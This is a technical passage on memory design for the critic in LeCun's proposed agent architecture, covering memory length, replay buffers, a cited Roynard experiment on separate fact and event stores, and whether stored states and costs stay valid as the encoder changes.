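The length of the memory is a more serious problem, because the critic has to learn to anticipate long-term outcomes from a short-term memory. If the memory holds 1,000 steps, no stored pair can link a careless movement to a joint that fails 100,000 steps later. Bootstrapping reduces this problem because each update needs only two successive states, so information about the failure can spread backwards over many updates. However, errors in the estimates spread the same way, and the agent must still keep or revisit the states in between.

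Reinforcement-learning systems handle much of this simply, with a replay buffer that stores past transitions and usually discards the oldest. An engineer could train LeCun's critic from such a buffer without solving the general problem of memory for agents. The buffer might still discard the only recording of a rare accident, so Roynard's point about forgetting matters more for an agent that has to run for years. Roynard says that the gap arises when people use such architectures in persistent agents, and that LeCun's paper is about learning rather than memory infrastructure.

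Roynard's experiment doesn't test the critic. In it, a language model answered 80 questions about long conversations, and accuracy rose from 33.4% to 46.3% when facts and events were in separate stores and the system knew in advance which one to search. LeCun admits that the memory's architecture and function are "somewhat fuzzy" and that getting it to work for complex planning may be difficult.

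The design also does not specify whether the agent should store the costs. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function, so the agent could store only the states and recompute their costs with the current weights when it trains the critic. This would solve the problem of outdated weights. But if the encoder has changed since the agent stored a state, the old embedding may no longer be a valid input to either the intrinsic cost or the critic. Storing the original camera images and sensor readings would avoid both problems, but it would take much more storage, and the agent would have to encode everything again.
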